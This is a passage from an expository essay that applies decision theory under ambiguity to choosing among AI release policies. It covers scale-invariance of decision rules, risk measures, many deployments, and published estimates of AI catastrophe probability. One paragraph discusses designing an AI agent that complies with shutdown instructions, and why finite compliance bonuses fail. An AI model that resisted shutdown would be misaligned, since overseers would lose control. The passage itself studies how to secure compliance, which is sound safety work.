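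They explain the low value by comparing it with a coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100. A loss of exactly $100 has a probability of 1/2 in the coin toss and zero in the continuous gamble. They overstate the contrast, though, by giving the coin toss a riskiness of $2,000 when their equation gives $200.

The repair can leave a regulator unable to rank two policies. Suppose a catastrophe in the AI example were equally likely to cost any amount between 0 and 100, instead of always costing 100. By Riedel and Hellmann's criterion, Broad's riskiness would be exactly 100 for every θ up to about 0.087, and Limited's would be exactly 100 for every θ up to about 0.11. The two releases would tie at θ = 0.05, and a better estimate of θ would not break the tie unless it were above about 0.087. The Aumann–Serrano index would still rank Broad as riskier at θ = 0.05, with a value of about 35 compared with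 30 for Limited.

Riedel and Hellmann also show that their extended measure can be inconsistent over time. It may rate one gamble as less risky than another today and then rate it as riskier tomorrow, no matter what people learn by then. A regulator relying on the measure could approve the release with the lower figure while knowing that the next review would reverse the ranking.

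## Whether the ranking should change with scale

The comparisons so far have mostly kept the size of a release and of a catastrophe fixed. A developer might later reach ten times as many people, discover that a catastrophe would be far worse than it had assumed, or deploy a system a thousand times instead of once. It might also change the units it uses to measure welfare. Under a sensible rule, the ranking can change in one of these cases and stay the same in another, so they should be considered separately.

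### Units and the zero point

If an analyst starts measuring welfare in hundredths of the old unit, Broad's benefit becomes 1,000 and the catastrophe becomes −10,000. Only the unit has changed, so the ranking should stay the same. Every rule keeps its ranking if the analyst also converts any settings measured in welfare. For example, a ξ of 40 in multiplier preferences becomes 4,000. A pessimism weight has no unit, so it doesn't need converting.

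A more demanding test is to move the zero of the utility scale, which in expected utility theory is as arbitrary as the zero of the Celsius scale. If the analyst adds 5 to the value of every outcome, every policy's expected value rises by 5 under every distribution. Every policy's score under maximin expected value and Hurwicz's rule then also rises by 5, and regrets stay the same because they are differences.

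Riskiness indices need a fixed zero because they treat gains and losses differently. In Hart's pair of bets, the Aumann–Serrano index was 20.8 for the small bet and 19.1 for the large one. If both bets paid 5 more in every outcome, the indices would be 7.4 and 13.8, and the large bet would be riskier. A regulator that uses an index must therefore decide which status quo to treat as zero. Before a release, the natural choice is a world without the system, but after a broad release it might be a world that already uses the system.

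### Multiplying all the stakes

Now suppose the benefits and harms of every policy really do become λ times as large, while the probabilities stay the same. For every distribution p,

E_p(λf) = λ × E_p(f).

Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change which distribution is worst for a policy or which is best. The lowest and highest expected values are therefore both λ times what they were, and so is any weighted average of them. Regret behaves in the same way:

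max over g of E_θ(λg) − E_θ(λf) = λ × R_θ(f).

If every payoff is multiplied by the same positive number λ, then each policy's score under maximin expected value, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret is also multiplied by λ, so the ranking stays the same. This scaling property, V(λf) = λV(f), is called positive homogeneity. Maximality and E-admissibility also give unchanged results, because they depend only on which of two expected values is larger.

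The smooth rule, which averages expected values after a curve has penalised low ones, can behave differently. Suppose the developer gives a weight of 0.9 to θ = 0.001 and 0.1 to θ = 0.25, and uses the curve φ(x) = −exp(−0.1x). At the original stakes, Broad's score is

−[0.9 × exp(−0.989) + 0.1 × exp(1.75)] = −0.910.

A certain benefit of 0.94 has the same score. The table gives this equivalent benefit for each policy at three sizes, divided by λ so that the rows are comparable.

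| Stakes multiplied by | Broad | Limited | Hold | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.79 | 4.55 | 0 | Broad |
| 1 | 0.94 | 3.52 | 0 | Limited |
| 10 | −15.2 | −4.95 | 0 | Hold |

When the stakes are tiny, the expected values are so close together that the curve between them is almost straight. The rule then nearly matches expected value at the weighted average θ of 0.0259, which is 7.15 for Broad. When the stakes are huge, the term for θ = 0.25 is far larger in magnitude than the other, and Broad's score per unit of scale approaches its lowest expected value, −17.5. A developer using this rule therefore moves from nearly maximising expected value to nearly following maximin as the stakes grow, switching from Broad to Limited when λ reaches about 0.6 and from Limited to Hold at about 2.9.

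With a power curve, the ranking stays the same when the stakes are scaled. If φ is the square root, multiplying the stakes by λ multiplies every term in the score by √λ. But the square root of a negative number isn't defined, so the developer would first have to choose a zero point low enough to make every expected value positive, and the ranking could depend on that choice.

The Aumann–Serrano and Foster–Hart measures double when the stakes double, so the ranking of gambles stays the same if all their stakes double. Decisions based on these measures can still change, because the threshold for accepting a gamble does not change with the stakes. At θ = 0.05, a limited release has a Foster–Hart measure of 116, so a society with a reserve of 120 can accept it. If the stakes double, the measure rises to 232 and the same society must refuse.

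| Rule | All values multiplied | A constant added to all values |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, maximin expected value, Hurwicz's rule, minimax regret | Same order | Same order |
| Smooth rule with an exponential curve | Order can change | Same order |
| Smooth rule with a power curve | Same order | Order can change |
| Variational and multiplier preferences | Order can change | Same order |
| Riskiness indices | Same order | Order can change |

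### Risk measures that respond to size

Positive homogeneity is one of the four properties that Artzner and colleagues required of a coherent risk measure, and it has had critics from the start. Herdegen and Khan (2022), in *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage for convex risk measures*, explain the main complaint, which is that a position a regulator finds acceptable stays acceptable however much a bank enlarges it. Suppose θ is known to be 0.001 and the regulator uses expected shortfall at the 5% level. For a broad release, the worst 50 of 1,000 cases consist of one catastrophe and 49 ordinary results. These 50 cases average 7.8, so the release passes easily. If a developer multiplied every outcome by 1,000, the average would be 7,800 and the release would pass by a wider margin, although a catastrophe would now mean a loss of 100,000.

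For a bank, this can make the risk limit worthless. Herdegen and Khan describe markets in which a trader can find a series of portfolios whose expected return rises without bound while their measured risk falls without bound. A regulator using a positively homogeneous measure can't rule this out in advance unless the measure is as strict as plain maximin. Herdegen and Khan propose a requirement called strong sensitivity to large losses, under which any position that could lose money must have a positive risk once it is scaled up enough.

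Convex risk measures leave room for this requirement. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, extended the theory of coherent measures to them. In the usual form, such a measure is

ρ(X) = max over p of [E_p(−X) − c(p)],

where c(p) is a penalty for implausible distributions. With the sign reversed, as Föllmer and Weber point out, this is the formula for variational preferences.

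A simple rearrangement shows what size does to the penalty:

min over p of [λE_p(f) + c(p)] = λ × min over p of [E_p(f) + c(p)/λ].

Multiplying the stakes by λ has the same effect on the ranking as dividing every penalty by λ. In the earlier example of variational preferences, a maximum penalty of 25 led to a broad release, 10 to a limited release and 5 to holding the system back. A developer that starts with a maximum of 25 should therefore switch to a limited release if the stakes become 2.5 times as large, and hold the system back if they become five times as large. At the larger stakes, its choice depends on distributions that it could disregard as implausible when the stakes were small.

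A rule like this need not expose its user to a Dutch book, even though the price of two identical bets is no longer twice the price of one. In *Convex Imprecise Previsions*, Pelessoni and Vicig study the highest price a person would pay for a gamble, and allow the price of a doubled gamble to be less than double. They show that these prices still avoid a sure loss as long as the person puts a price of zero on a gamble that always pays zero.

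*Liquidity, risk measures, and concentration of measure* (Lacker, 2015) proposes looking at the whole curve of ρ(λX) as λ rises instead of a single number. If a position is unacceptable, its measured risk grows at least in proportion to its size. For small positions, the ratio ρ(λX)/λ approaches a coherent measure, as it did for the smooth rule in the table above.

Lacker also answers an objection by Acerbi and Scandolo that is important for AI. They argue that if large positions are disproportionately dangerous, this is because big holdings are hard to sell, so the extra danger belongs in the value of the portfolio and not in the risk measure. Lacker replies that a convex measure recovers the coherent one for small positions, and that its curve depends closely on what the position contains. This answers the technical complaint, but a regulator must still choose where to represent the extra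 danger. If it thinks a release ten times as large could do a hundred times the harm, it can write that into the value of the catastrophe, or leave the value alone and use a rule that becomes more cautious with size.

### Absolute and relative ambiguity aversion

Economists study the same properties in people's attitudes to ambiguity. Someone has constant absolute ambiguity aversion if their attitude stays the same when every prospect improves by the same amount. They have constant relative ambiguity aversion if it stays the same when every prospect is multiplied by the same factor.

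Baillon and Placido (2019), in *Testing constant absolute and relative ambiguity aversion*, devised simple tests of both properties. Suppose an urn holds ten red balls and ten others that are yellow or green in an unknown proportion, and a person values a bet on yellow at p, meaning they like it exactly as much as a known probability p of winning the same prize. If red now wins too, the chance of winning rises by 1/2 whatever the mix of yellow and green, so constant absolute aversion requires the person to value the new bet at p + 1/2. Removing the red balls instead doubles the chance of drawing yellow, so constant relative aversion requires a value of 2p. A maximin chooser who believes there are between three and seven yellow balls values the three bets at 0.15, 0.65 and 0.30, and so passes both tests.

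In Baillon and Placido's experiment, participants on the whole became less averse to ambiguity as their prospects improved, in both absolute and relative terms. About 40% of them fitted constant absolute aversion, and a similar share fitted decreasing absolute aversion. *Ellsberg Re-revisited*, an experiment with students and policy makers, also found decreasing absolute aversion but constant relative aversion.

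A square-root curve produces that second pattern. With this curve, the person in the earlier example who thinks Ellsberg's unknown balls are all black or all yellow values a $100 bet on black at $16.67. If they were also certain to receive $1,000, the bet would add $33.06 to the value of what they have, almost the $33.33 that a person indifferent to ambiguity would pay. *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes* (Fabbri, Principi and Stanca, 2024) characterises decreasing absolute aversion by this kind of effect, in which adding a sure amount to a prospect raises the prospect's value by at least that amount. The result doesn't assume that people like to hedge.

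Neither experiment supports the exponential curve's implication that caution grows as stakes rise. But Baillon and Placido offered prizes of €30, and participants in their ambiguity tests could not lose money. Their results are weak evidence of how people would, or should, respond as the size of a possible catastrophe grows.

The answer also depends on whether money or welfare is scaled up. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Wealth Effects*, define attitudes to ambiguity in terms of wealth and find that, defined this way, they depend on attitudes to risk. If utility is the logarithm of money, multiplying everybody's money by ten adds the same constant to utility in every state. Adding a constant does not change the ranking under an exponential smooth rule, so the ranking stays the same, although multiplying welfare by ten can reverse it. If someone's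 utility is −exp(−ac), with a above zero, adding w to their wealth multiplies every utility by exp(−aw), so becoming richer has the same effect as shrinking the stakes.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that a person's aversion to ambiguity can consistently rise, fall or stay constant as wealth increases only if their attitude to risk doesn't change with wealth. For people who meet that condition, Hurwicz's rule and maximin always imply constant absolute aversion to ambiguity. An economist who believes that richer people mind ambiguity less therefore has a reason to reject both rules as descriptions of behaviour. That doesn't make them bad rules for a regulator, but it does mean that doubling every monetary figure in a cost–benefit study doesn't necessarily double the welfare at stake.

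### Why small decisions can mislead

If a rule were always close to expected value, the choice between them would hardly matter. Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, examine when that is so. They measure how far a person's choices violate the independence axiom, on which expected utility depends. For two prospects x and y with non-negative payoffs, let φ(x, y) be the size of the violation in money when the person mixes them half and half. The theorem adds up the violations as the stakes repeatedly double, discounting by half each time:

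φ(x, y) + φ(2x, 2y)/2 + φ(4x, 4y)/4 + …

If this sum is at most some number Θ for every pair of prospects, there is a single probability distribution under which every prospect's expected value is within Θ of the person's valuation of it.

Maximin fails this condition. In Ellsberg's urn, a maximin chooser values $100 bets on black and on yellow at $0 each, but values a half-and-half mixture of the two at $33.33, so the violation is $33.33. Doubling the prizes to $200 doubles the violation to $66.67. Every term in the sum is therefore $33.33, and the sum grows without bound.

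In the urn example, no single distribution gives expected values close to maximin's. Black and yellow together have a probability of 2/3, so any distribution gives at least one of them 1/3 or more and values a bet on it at $33.33 or more, while maximin values it at $0. With a prize of $1 million, the gap is at least $333,333. The same reasoning applies to every positively homogeneous rule. If such a rule stays within Θ of expected value at every scale λ, dividing by λ shows that the two differ by at most Θ/λ on the original prospect. Since λ can be arbitrarily large, they must be equal.

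Some smooth rules do satisfy the condition. One of Chambers and Echenique's examples uses the curve z − exp(−z), which is strongly bent near zero but almost straight for large z. Because exp(−z) lies between 0 and 1 whenever z isn't negative, the score is within 1 of expected value under the weighted average of the distributions. They argue that behaviour at high stakes determines whether expected value is a good approximation. They don't claim that people become indifferent to ambiguity when the stakes are high.

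The restriction to non-negative payoffs is crucial for AI. Broad has an expected value of −17.5 at θ = 0.25, where exp(−z) is about 40 million. A regulator could avoid negative numbers by measuring payoffs relative to the catastrophe, so that −100 becomes 0. The rule would then be almost indistinguishable from expected value in the running example. The regulator's choice of zero therefore determines whether this curve is extremely cautious or hardly cautious at all.

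### A larger catastrophe with the same benefits

All of these results multiply benefits and harms by the same factor. New evidence about an AI system is more likely to change only one of them. Write L for the loss in a catastrophe, which has been 100 so far. At θ = 0.25, Broad is worth 7.5 − L/4 and Limited is worth 5.25 − L/8. Under maximin expected value, the developer should release broadly if L is below 18, make a limited release if L is between 18 and 42, and hold the system back if L is above 42. The ranking changes even though the rule is scale-invariant, because raising L increases the harm relative to the benefits.

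Other rules respond too, but at different points.

| Rule | Broad wins up to L of about | Limited wins up to L of about |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin expected value | 18 | 42 |
| Minimax regret | 46 | 121 |
| Hurwicz's rule with α = 0.35 | 77 | 130 |
| Expected value at θ = 0.0158 | 490 | 750 |

The reason is easiest to see for a release that brings a benefit B if all goes well and a loss L otherwise. If the probability of catastrophe is q, its expected value is B(1 − q) − Lq. Setting this to zero gives the break-even probability,

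q = B/(B + L).

Multiplying B and L by the same number leaves the break-even probability q unchanged, but when L is much larger than B, multiplying only L by ten reduces q to roughly a tenth of its previous value. With a benefit of 10 and a loss of a million, q is about 0.001%.

The rules agree on the best policy if L is small or large enough. When L is below 18, Broad is best at every θ from 0.001 to 0.25. When L is above about 12,000, Hold is best at every θ in that range. Any rule that selects a policy that is best across the whole range gives the same answer in these cases, so somebody convinced that the loss would be vastly larger than the benefits doesn't need to choose between maximin and expected value. The result for large L depends on the lowest θ being above zero. If the evidence allowed θ = 0, Broad would be best there however large the loss, and maximality would never rule it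 out.

If a catastrophe would be an infinite loss, any positive probability of it gives a policy an expected value of minus infinity, so Broad and Limited tie even though Limited halves the chance of catastrophe. If holding back also carries a tiny risk of catastrophe, all three policies tie. The expected loss can be infinite even when every possible loss is finite. For example, if the loss is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite.

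Bounded utility avoids these infinities by setting a floor on how bad an outcome can be. With a floor of −1,000, the break-even probability for a benefit of 10 cannot fall below 0.99%. But outcomes near the floor have almost the same utility, even when their losses are very different. Suppose the utility of a loss of x is −1,000 × (1 − exp(−x/1,000)). A loss of 5,000 then has a utility of about −993, and a loss of 10,000 has a utility of about −1,000. A developer with this utility function would give up very little to halve the larger loss, which seems wrong if the losses are lives.

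### Putting catastrophe above everything else

Another way to handle an overriding harm is to refuse to trade it against any benefit. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) develop this idea in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* for a related problem, designing an AI agent that shuts down when a person tells it to.

Suppose a designer gives the agent a bonus for complying with a shutdown instruction. The bonus has to be larger than anything the agent could gain by carrying on. If each task is worth up to 5, a bonus of 20 outweighs three tasks but not five. No finite bonus is enough for every possible number of tasks. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5, so the agent would rank good and bad ways of doing its task equally.

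Benavoli and colleagues therefore use lexicographic utilities. The agent first compares options by whether they comply with the instruction, and considers how well they accomplish the task only to break ties. Such preferences are non-Archimedean, meaning that no number of small gains in task performance can outweigh a failure to comply.

A lexicographic rule would compare deployment policies first by their probability of catastrophe. In the running example, it would always choose Hold, no matter how large the benefits of deployment or how small θ was. Unlike an infinite loss, it would still rank Limited above Broad. But Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a strict rule against killing might forbid an agent to drive a car, because every drive carries some chance of a fatal accident.

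They consider shutdown more manageable because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, as a pilot does for an autopilot switching off. Avoiding an AI catastrophe has neither advantage. If holding a system back also carried some risk, perhaps from a careless rival, a lexicographic rule would choose between policies based on differences in risk as small as one in a billion and ignore all their benefits. The evidence leaves θ anywhere from 0.001 to 0.25, so it can't establish differences that small.

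A regulator could treat all probabilities below some limit as equal, so that benefits count again once a policy is safe enough. It would then have to decide whether the limit applies to each deployment separately or to all of them together.

### A thousand deployments

Suppose 1,000 organisations each deploy the same system, and the probability that any one deployment causes a catastrophe is somewhere between 0.00001 and 0.001. All the deployments share the same unknown probability p, and given p they are independent. The probability of at least one catastrophe is then

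1 − (1 − p)^1000,

which is about 0.01 at the low end and 0.63 at the high end. Each deployment would meet a limit of one in a thousand, but the chance of a catastrophe somewhere could be nearly two in three.

| Number of deployments | Lowest total probability | Highest total probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.095 | 0.99995 |
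| 100,000 | 0.63 | Almost 1 |

The gap between the lowest and highest estimates of the total probability of catastrophe is tiny for one deployment, very wide for a few thousand, and narrower again when there are so many deployments that even the low estimate makes a catastrophe likely.

Increasing the number of deployments averages out independent variation in their losses, as it does for an insurer with thousands of customers, but it doesn't reduce an error about the mean that affects every deployment in the same direction. Lacker considers independent losses that follow a standard normal distribution. On a measure equivalent to multiplier preferences, the risk of the average of n such losses is 1/(2n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If the losses instead share an unknown mean somewhere between 0 and 0.5, the worst-case risk of the average is 0.5 + 1/(2n). This falls from 1 with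 a single loss to 0.505 with a hundred, but always stays above 0.5.

The result would be different if each deployment had its own probability and errors in one direction tended to offset errors in the other. Suppose each probability were independently either 0.00001 or 0.001, with even chances. The total probability of a catastrophe would then be about 0.40, with no remaining doubt about that number. If the deployments instead shared one probability, with the same even chances, the total would be either 0.01 or 0.63, which averages 0.32. Someone who only wants the lowest chance of any catastrophe would prefer the shared case, because catastrophes are concentrated in the case where the probability is 0.001. Someone averse to ambiguity might prefer the definite 0.40. A maximin chooser who knows only the range for each deployment, and can't assume that errors offset each other, has to allow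 for every probability being 0.001 and gets 0.63 either way.

Independence given p is also an assumption. If every copy of the system has the same flaw and the same event would trigger it in all of them, a thousand deployments might fail together or not at all, and the probability of at least one failure could be as low as it is for a single deployment. A regulator therefore needs to know how failures are correlated before it can calculate the probability for all deployments from the probability for one.

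Even a single deployment may have negative expected value. If each deployment brings a benefit of 0.01 and a catastrophe causes a loss of 100, the break-even probability is about 0.0001, well inside the range. The limit of one in a thousand doesn't account for this because it ignores how small each deployment's benefit is.

### Irreversible harm

The case against scale-invariance seems most persuasive when a loss is permanent. A society can recover from a small accident but perhaps not from one a thousand times as large, so a rule that treats the two the same way may seem reckless. If θ is at most 0.05, maximin expected value approves a broad release both at the original scale and when all the stakes are 1,000 times as large.

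But if society can't recover from the larger accident, that accident is more than 1,000 times as bad. The stakes then haven't grown in proportion, so a scale-invariant rule can rank the policies differently. Suppose a release ten times as large brings ten times the benefits, and θ is still at most 0.05. Maximin expected value favours Broad if a catastrophe is also ten times as bad, Limited if it is 20 times as bad, and Hold if it is 30 times as bad. Permanence is a reason to assign a larger L, which people can inspect and debate more easily than the bend in a curve.

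A rule that becomes more cautious as the stakes rise also gives developers a reason to split their decisions. Under the exponential smooth rule in the first table, a developer should make a limited release. If it splits the plan into ten regional releases, each with a tenth of the stakes and all depending on the same θ, the rule favours a broad release in every region. Together, these amount to the broad release that the rule rejected. Bradley's proposal to demand more confidence as the stakes rise has the same weakness, since a smaller decision can be evaluated with a narrower set of probabilities. Under maximin expected value, splitting a release this way makes no difference.

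Defenders of size-sensitive rules can reply that a regulator should assess all ten releases together. That would work for one developer, but several developers might release systems that share an unknown danger, and none would have a reason to count the others' releases in its own stakes.

There is still a case for a fixed limit when the regulator can't trust the developer's value for L, which may be the hardest number in the calculation to estimate. Unlike a scale-invariant ranking, a reserve that accepts a release at one size but refuses it at twice that size offers some protection against an understated loss. To prevent developers from avoiding the limit by splitting a release, the regulator would have to count towards the limit every release that depends on the same danger, whichever company makes it.

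## How wide the range of probabilities is for AI catastrophe

The rules disagree about the three AI policies because each policy is best somewhere in the range for θ, the probability that the system is dangerous. A narrower range could make the choice of rule matter much less.

### What people have estimated

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe run from well under 1% to almost 100%, but they aren't all about the same event. Some are about human extinction. Others are about existential catastrophe, which also includes events that leave survivors but permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Still others are about disasters that civilisation would survive.

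The most elaborate forecasts of extinction come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022. AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) spent months trying to change each other's minds. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% (Lohn 2026, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*). The median AI expert put it at 3%, and the middle half of the AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12% (Narayanan and Kapoor 2024, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*).

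The running example's probabilities, 0.001 and 0.25, are the medians of the sceptical and concerned groups in a later study by the same institute. They are for existential catastrophe, not extinction. The two events are easy to confuse. Lohn's brief, for example, uses both terms for the same event.

In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The question didn't mention AI, so the estimates include other causes. One respondent put the probability of extinction alone below 10%. The respondents were attending a summit on existential risk, and most people who attend one already think the risk is serious.

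MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) is the largest recent survey on catastrophes smaller than extinction, covering 272 experts and 24 kinds of AI risk. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average probability of catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% without new safeguards. With cost-effective safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that the highest averages without new safeguards were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21% for cyberattacks and weapons. These figures are a poor guide to the probability of extinction, because a single severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in damage.

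AI systems now forecast AI catastrophe too. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which they put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

| Who gave the estimate | When | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
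| Sceptical group | Published 2024 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median 0.1% |
| Concerned group | Published 2024 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median 25% |
| 59 AI safety and existential risk leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | Median 25% |
| 272 AI experts | Published June 2026 | Catastrophe from each of 24 AI risks by 2030 | Mean of at least 10% for 18 risks |
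| AI forecasters | 2026 | AI kills about a billion people by 2050 | Below 5% |

Individual researchers also gave figures in the late summer and autumn of 2026. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill all humans in the next decade at more than 10%, in a post covered by CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), by a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

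Scribner collected several more estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said 10% to 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome, Elon Musk about 20%, and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy 99.99%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, called any number a wild guess but thought doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These people may mean different things by "doom". Scribner notes that some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

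### Opinions and probability sets

A survey records the probabilities that its respondents happen to hold, and that range can be wider or narrower than the evidence supports.

The range of estimates is too wide if some respondents have misread the evidence. Its width can change the developer's choice. If the developer extended the range to 0.5 to include Irving's estimate, the largest regret would be 45 for Broad, 20.5 for Limited and 9.89 for Hold, so minimax regret would select Hold instead of Limited. Irving says he isn't claiming precision. He chose a figure near 50% because several basic disputes about AI remain open, so his estimate partly reflects ignorance.

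A survey's range can also be too narrow. The running example uses the medians of two groups as its endpoints, which leaves out about half the sceptics, who gave lower probabilities, and about half the concerned group, who gave higher ones. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that future forecasters could start from the tournament's published medians and adjust them only slightly, which would narrow the range without any new evidence.

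Most forecasts also don't specify a policy. Someone might give a low probability because they expect governments to restrict dangerous systems. A developer that released its system broadly because of that low probability would be undermining the assumption behind the forecast.

A survey can ask about the probability of catastrophe without asking for a number. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* draws on the answers of 111 national security professionals. According to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% of respondents thought the probability of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed their threshold for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. This is close to the comparison a decision-maker needs, which is between the probability and a break-even point. But each answer combines a judgement about probability with a judgement about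 how much leadership is worth, so the survey can't supply a range for θ.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction risk.

One way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe is to count similar past events, as a car insurer counts accidents. But no past event closely resembles human extinction caused by AI. Some argue that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide little evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

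Another way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe is to calculate it from a theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers can use physics and thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones occur. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government.

That leaves the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a good track record can't support it. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but the second never reports anything below 1%, so an event with a one-in-a-million chance gets a forecast 10,000 times too high. Such events are so rare that this hardly affects the second forecaster's score. Telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another.

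They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to work on it, and some scoring methods penalize forecasters infinitely for giving zero probability to something that then happens. They leave aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict others' freedom.

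Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and shouldn't restrict AI development. In the running example, a developer applying this test would release broadly, because Broad is the best policy at θ = 0.001. The lowest probability therefore determines the choice under this test, just as the highest determines it under maximin expected value. Unreliable estimates alone don't justify using either probability. The case for using the lowest rests on their political principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

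Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, strongly disagrees with them about the danger but sympathises with their standard of evidence. She compares science to a court that excludes hearsay. Both reach some truths slowly, but she thinks looser standards would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than careful AI regulation. She worries that with AI there may not be enough time for such a slow process. For climate change, 94 years passed between Svante Arrhenius's 1896 estimate of how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet and the first international scientific assessment.

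Cotra illustrates how quickly evidence on AI goes out of date with a randomised trial, which found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed programmers down a little. When researchers tried to repeat it with tools from late 2025, participants dropped out or changed their tasks because they didn't want to risk having to work without AI. She still thinks scientists could agree on enough to justify serious technical standards before it is too late. Irving doesn't expect the main disputes to end in time and wants a pause now.

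Harford, an economist and journalist, doubts that exchanging estimates is useful. A good forecast needs a measurable event and a deadline, but if a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to check it. Even an accurate number may not help with a decision. Harford describes a mainframe maker that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether laptops and game consoles would supply it. Similarly, a developer that knew the exact probability of an AI catastrophe this century would still have to find out how much its own release added to that probability.

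In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) is unsure how worried to be and doesn't argue for any particular position. He explains that he nevertheless joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because the stakes are so high that he wants more people to think about the problem. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This calculation uses only the change in the probability, although the probability must be at least 0.1% for that reduction to be possible.

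### Belief and plausibility

A developer that doesn't want to rely on a spread of opinions can try to build the range from evidence. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) looked for comparable events, an approach that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. Depending on how one interprets and combines these events, they suggest a probability of AI-caused extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. With this range for θ, maximin expected value would select Hold. With any one of the averages, which run from about 0.03% to 4%, it would select Broad.

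Lohn proposes measuring the evidence for a catastrophe separately from the evidence against one. Suppose someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The belief in a star, which measures the evidence for it, is 1/6, because only one side certainly has a star. Its plausibility, which is 1 minus the evidence against it, is 4/6, because two sides certainly don't have one. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, the share of the sides seen so far that have a star.

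An expert's view of an AI catastrophe can take the same form. Let C be the expert's certainty that it will happen, N the certainty that it won't, and I the ignorance that remains, so that the three add up to 1. Then

belief = C, plausibility = C + I, probability = C / (C + N).

Experts with very different views can give the same probability. An expert with C = 0.25 and N = 0.75 gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.25 and a plausibility of 0.25. With C = 0.001 and N = 0.003, the probability is still 0.25 but the plausibility is 0.997, because the expert admits to knowing almost nothing. The sceptical and concerned groups could even agree about the evidence for a catastrophe. If both had C = 0.0005, the sceptics would reach their probability of 0.001 with N = 0.4995, and the concerned group would reach its 0.25 with N = 0.0015. Lohn expects from the reasons the groups gave that their beliefs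 differed too, but nobody asked them about this.

In Lohn's example of combining experts' views, expert A is 15% certain of a catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain. If neither admits any ignorance, they are 85% and 80% certain that there won't be one. Multiplying each of A's certainties by each of B's gives four products.

| | B: catastrophe (0.20) | B: no catastrophe (0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03 | 0.12 |
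| A: no catastrophe (0.85) | 0.17 | 0.68 |

The experts agree on a catastrophe in the cell worth 0.03 and on no catastrophe in the cell worth 0.68. They conflict in the other two cells, which total 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so both the belief and the plausibility are 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which leaves the belief at 0.03 and raises the plausibility to 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

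Suppose, for illustration, that the developer used these numbers for θ. With θ at 0.042, Broad has an expected value of 5.38 and Limited 3.77, so the developer should release broadly. With θ ranging from 0.03 to 0.32, the lowest expected value is −25.2 for Broad, −10.96 for Limited and 0 for Hold, so a developer using maximin expected value would choose Hold.

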